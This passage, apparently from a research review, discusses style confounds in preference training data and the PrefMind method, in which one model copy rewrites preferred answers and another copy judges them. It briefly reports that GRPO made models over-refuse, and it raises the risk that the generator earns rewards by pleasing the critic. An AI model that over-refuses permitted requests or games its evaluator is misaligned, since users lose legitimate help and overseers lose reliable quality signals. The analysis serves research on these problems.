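If the larger model always writes the selected answer and the smaller model the rejected one, a difference in style can reveal which is which. For example, if the larger model uses bullets in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based only on bullets is right 75% of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't weaken the pattern, because each model still uses bullets at about the same rate. With many models in the pool, an answer with bullets is sometimes selected and sometimes rejected, so the pattern tends to average out unless the better models use more bullets.

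Curci and colleagues trained six open models on two datasets with the same prompts. For the first dataset, many models wrote the answers and a judge model ranked them. All six trained models improved on average with this data. For the second, Qwen3-4B wrote every selected answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Three of the six models got worse with this data, and the other three stayed about the same or improved far less than with the first.

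They then tried other pairs of models and another student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, for which the prompts had originally been chosen. Data from many models raised this student's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while data from single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more models without a judge made up part of the difference for most students, which suggests that variety among the models writing the answers itself helps.

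This conflicts with the results for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, where one pair of models did as well as a large pool with a judge. Curci and colleagues used mostly older or smaller student models, and their pairs came from different models, but neither paper varies these factors enough to explain the disagreement. Curci and colleagues also report that the developers of Olmo 3 used both kinds of data and found them complementary, which would make sense if each kind had faults that the other lacked.

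The criticism is about what the direction consists of, not whether there is one. A model that picks up bullets from its training pairs has learned a difference between selected and rejected texts, just as the model with 81 bold sections did. Formatting was the researchers' goal in the bold-sections test, but in ordinary training it is a side effect that can displace the improvement the developer wanted. Length may play a similar part in the best Qwen dataset, where the rejected answers were longer on average than the selected ones. Geng and colleagues think this may be because the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Learning not to ramble is useful only to a model that sometimes rambles.

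An in-context reviser trained on such pairs would have the same problem. It could lower its loss by rewriting a small model's answer in a larger model's style, whether or not the content improved.

### Training a model to improve the preferred answer

All these methods leave it to chance whether the model goes beyond the selected text. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, make that the explicit goal. Their method, PrefMind, trains a model to rewrite the answer that people preferred and rewards it if the new version is better still. It works with questions about images and uses two copies of Qwen3-VL, a Qwen model that reads both images and text. One copy, the generator, writes answers, and the other, the critic, compares them. For each pair of answers in the training data:

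1. The critic explains which answer it thinks people preferred. The generator reads the explanation and makes its own judgment, and the critic then reads the generator's reasons and may change its mind. The human label stays hidden from both.
2. If the generator and the revised critic are both right, the generator rewrites the preferred answer, with both critiques in its prompt.
3. The critic compares the new answer with the preferred one, in random order and without knowing which is new. The generator's reward for writing depends on which one it picks.

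Reinforcement learning updates both copies, with separate rewards for correct judgments and for helping the critic correct a mistake. The generator's prompt for the rewrite doesn't include the rejected answer, so that answer affects the new one only through the critiques. This is closer to editing than to comparing independent texts, because the new answer starts from a particular draft and the critiques can identify specific faults in it.

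An ideal reviser also reaches a higher mean reward when it starts from the better answer. In the three-answer calculation, the mean is 1.27 when the drafts are the rejected answers from the training pairs and 1.34 when they are the selected ones. This difference is modest, so PrefMind can do much more only if the critiques contribute something.

Zou and colleagues trained on 39,369 human-labelled pairs about helpfulness and safety. At test time, the generator answered without a draft or a critic. The table gives its average over eight measures of safety, helpfulness and general ability, several of which GPT-4.1 scored.

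| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| PPO | 59.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| GRPO | 61.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| PrefMind | 59.3 | 73.3 | 76.4 |

PrefMind scored highest with the two larger models but below GRPO and DPO with the smallest. Zou and colleagues suggest that a small model may be unable to understand a preference well enough to act on it. GRPO made the larger models refuse too often, which lowered its averages. On a test of safe and useful answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's usefulness score fell from 92.2 to 24.0 under GRPO but only to 89.2 under PrefMind.

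These gains in first answers are among the better evidence that practice in revising can carry over to writing them. They are less informative about extrapolation, because the critic decides whether a new answer beats the human-preferred one, and no person checked those decisions in the reported tests. The generator could earn rewards by learning which answers the critic rates highly. In the 4-billion-parameter runs, the critic was also less accurate after receiving the generator's reasons than before.

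In experiments by Zou and colleagues, the average gain for the 4-billion-parameter size fell from 2.43 points to 0.42 when one model played both roles. Giving more weight to judging and less to writing made the judgments more accurate but the answers worse. Zou and colleagues did not test a version in which the generator writes a fresh answer from the prompt alone, instead of rewriting a draft, and that answer is compared with the same preferred text. This test would show whether the generator gained from improving a good answer or only from having to beat one.
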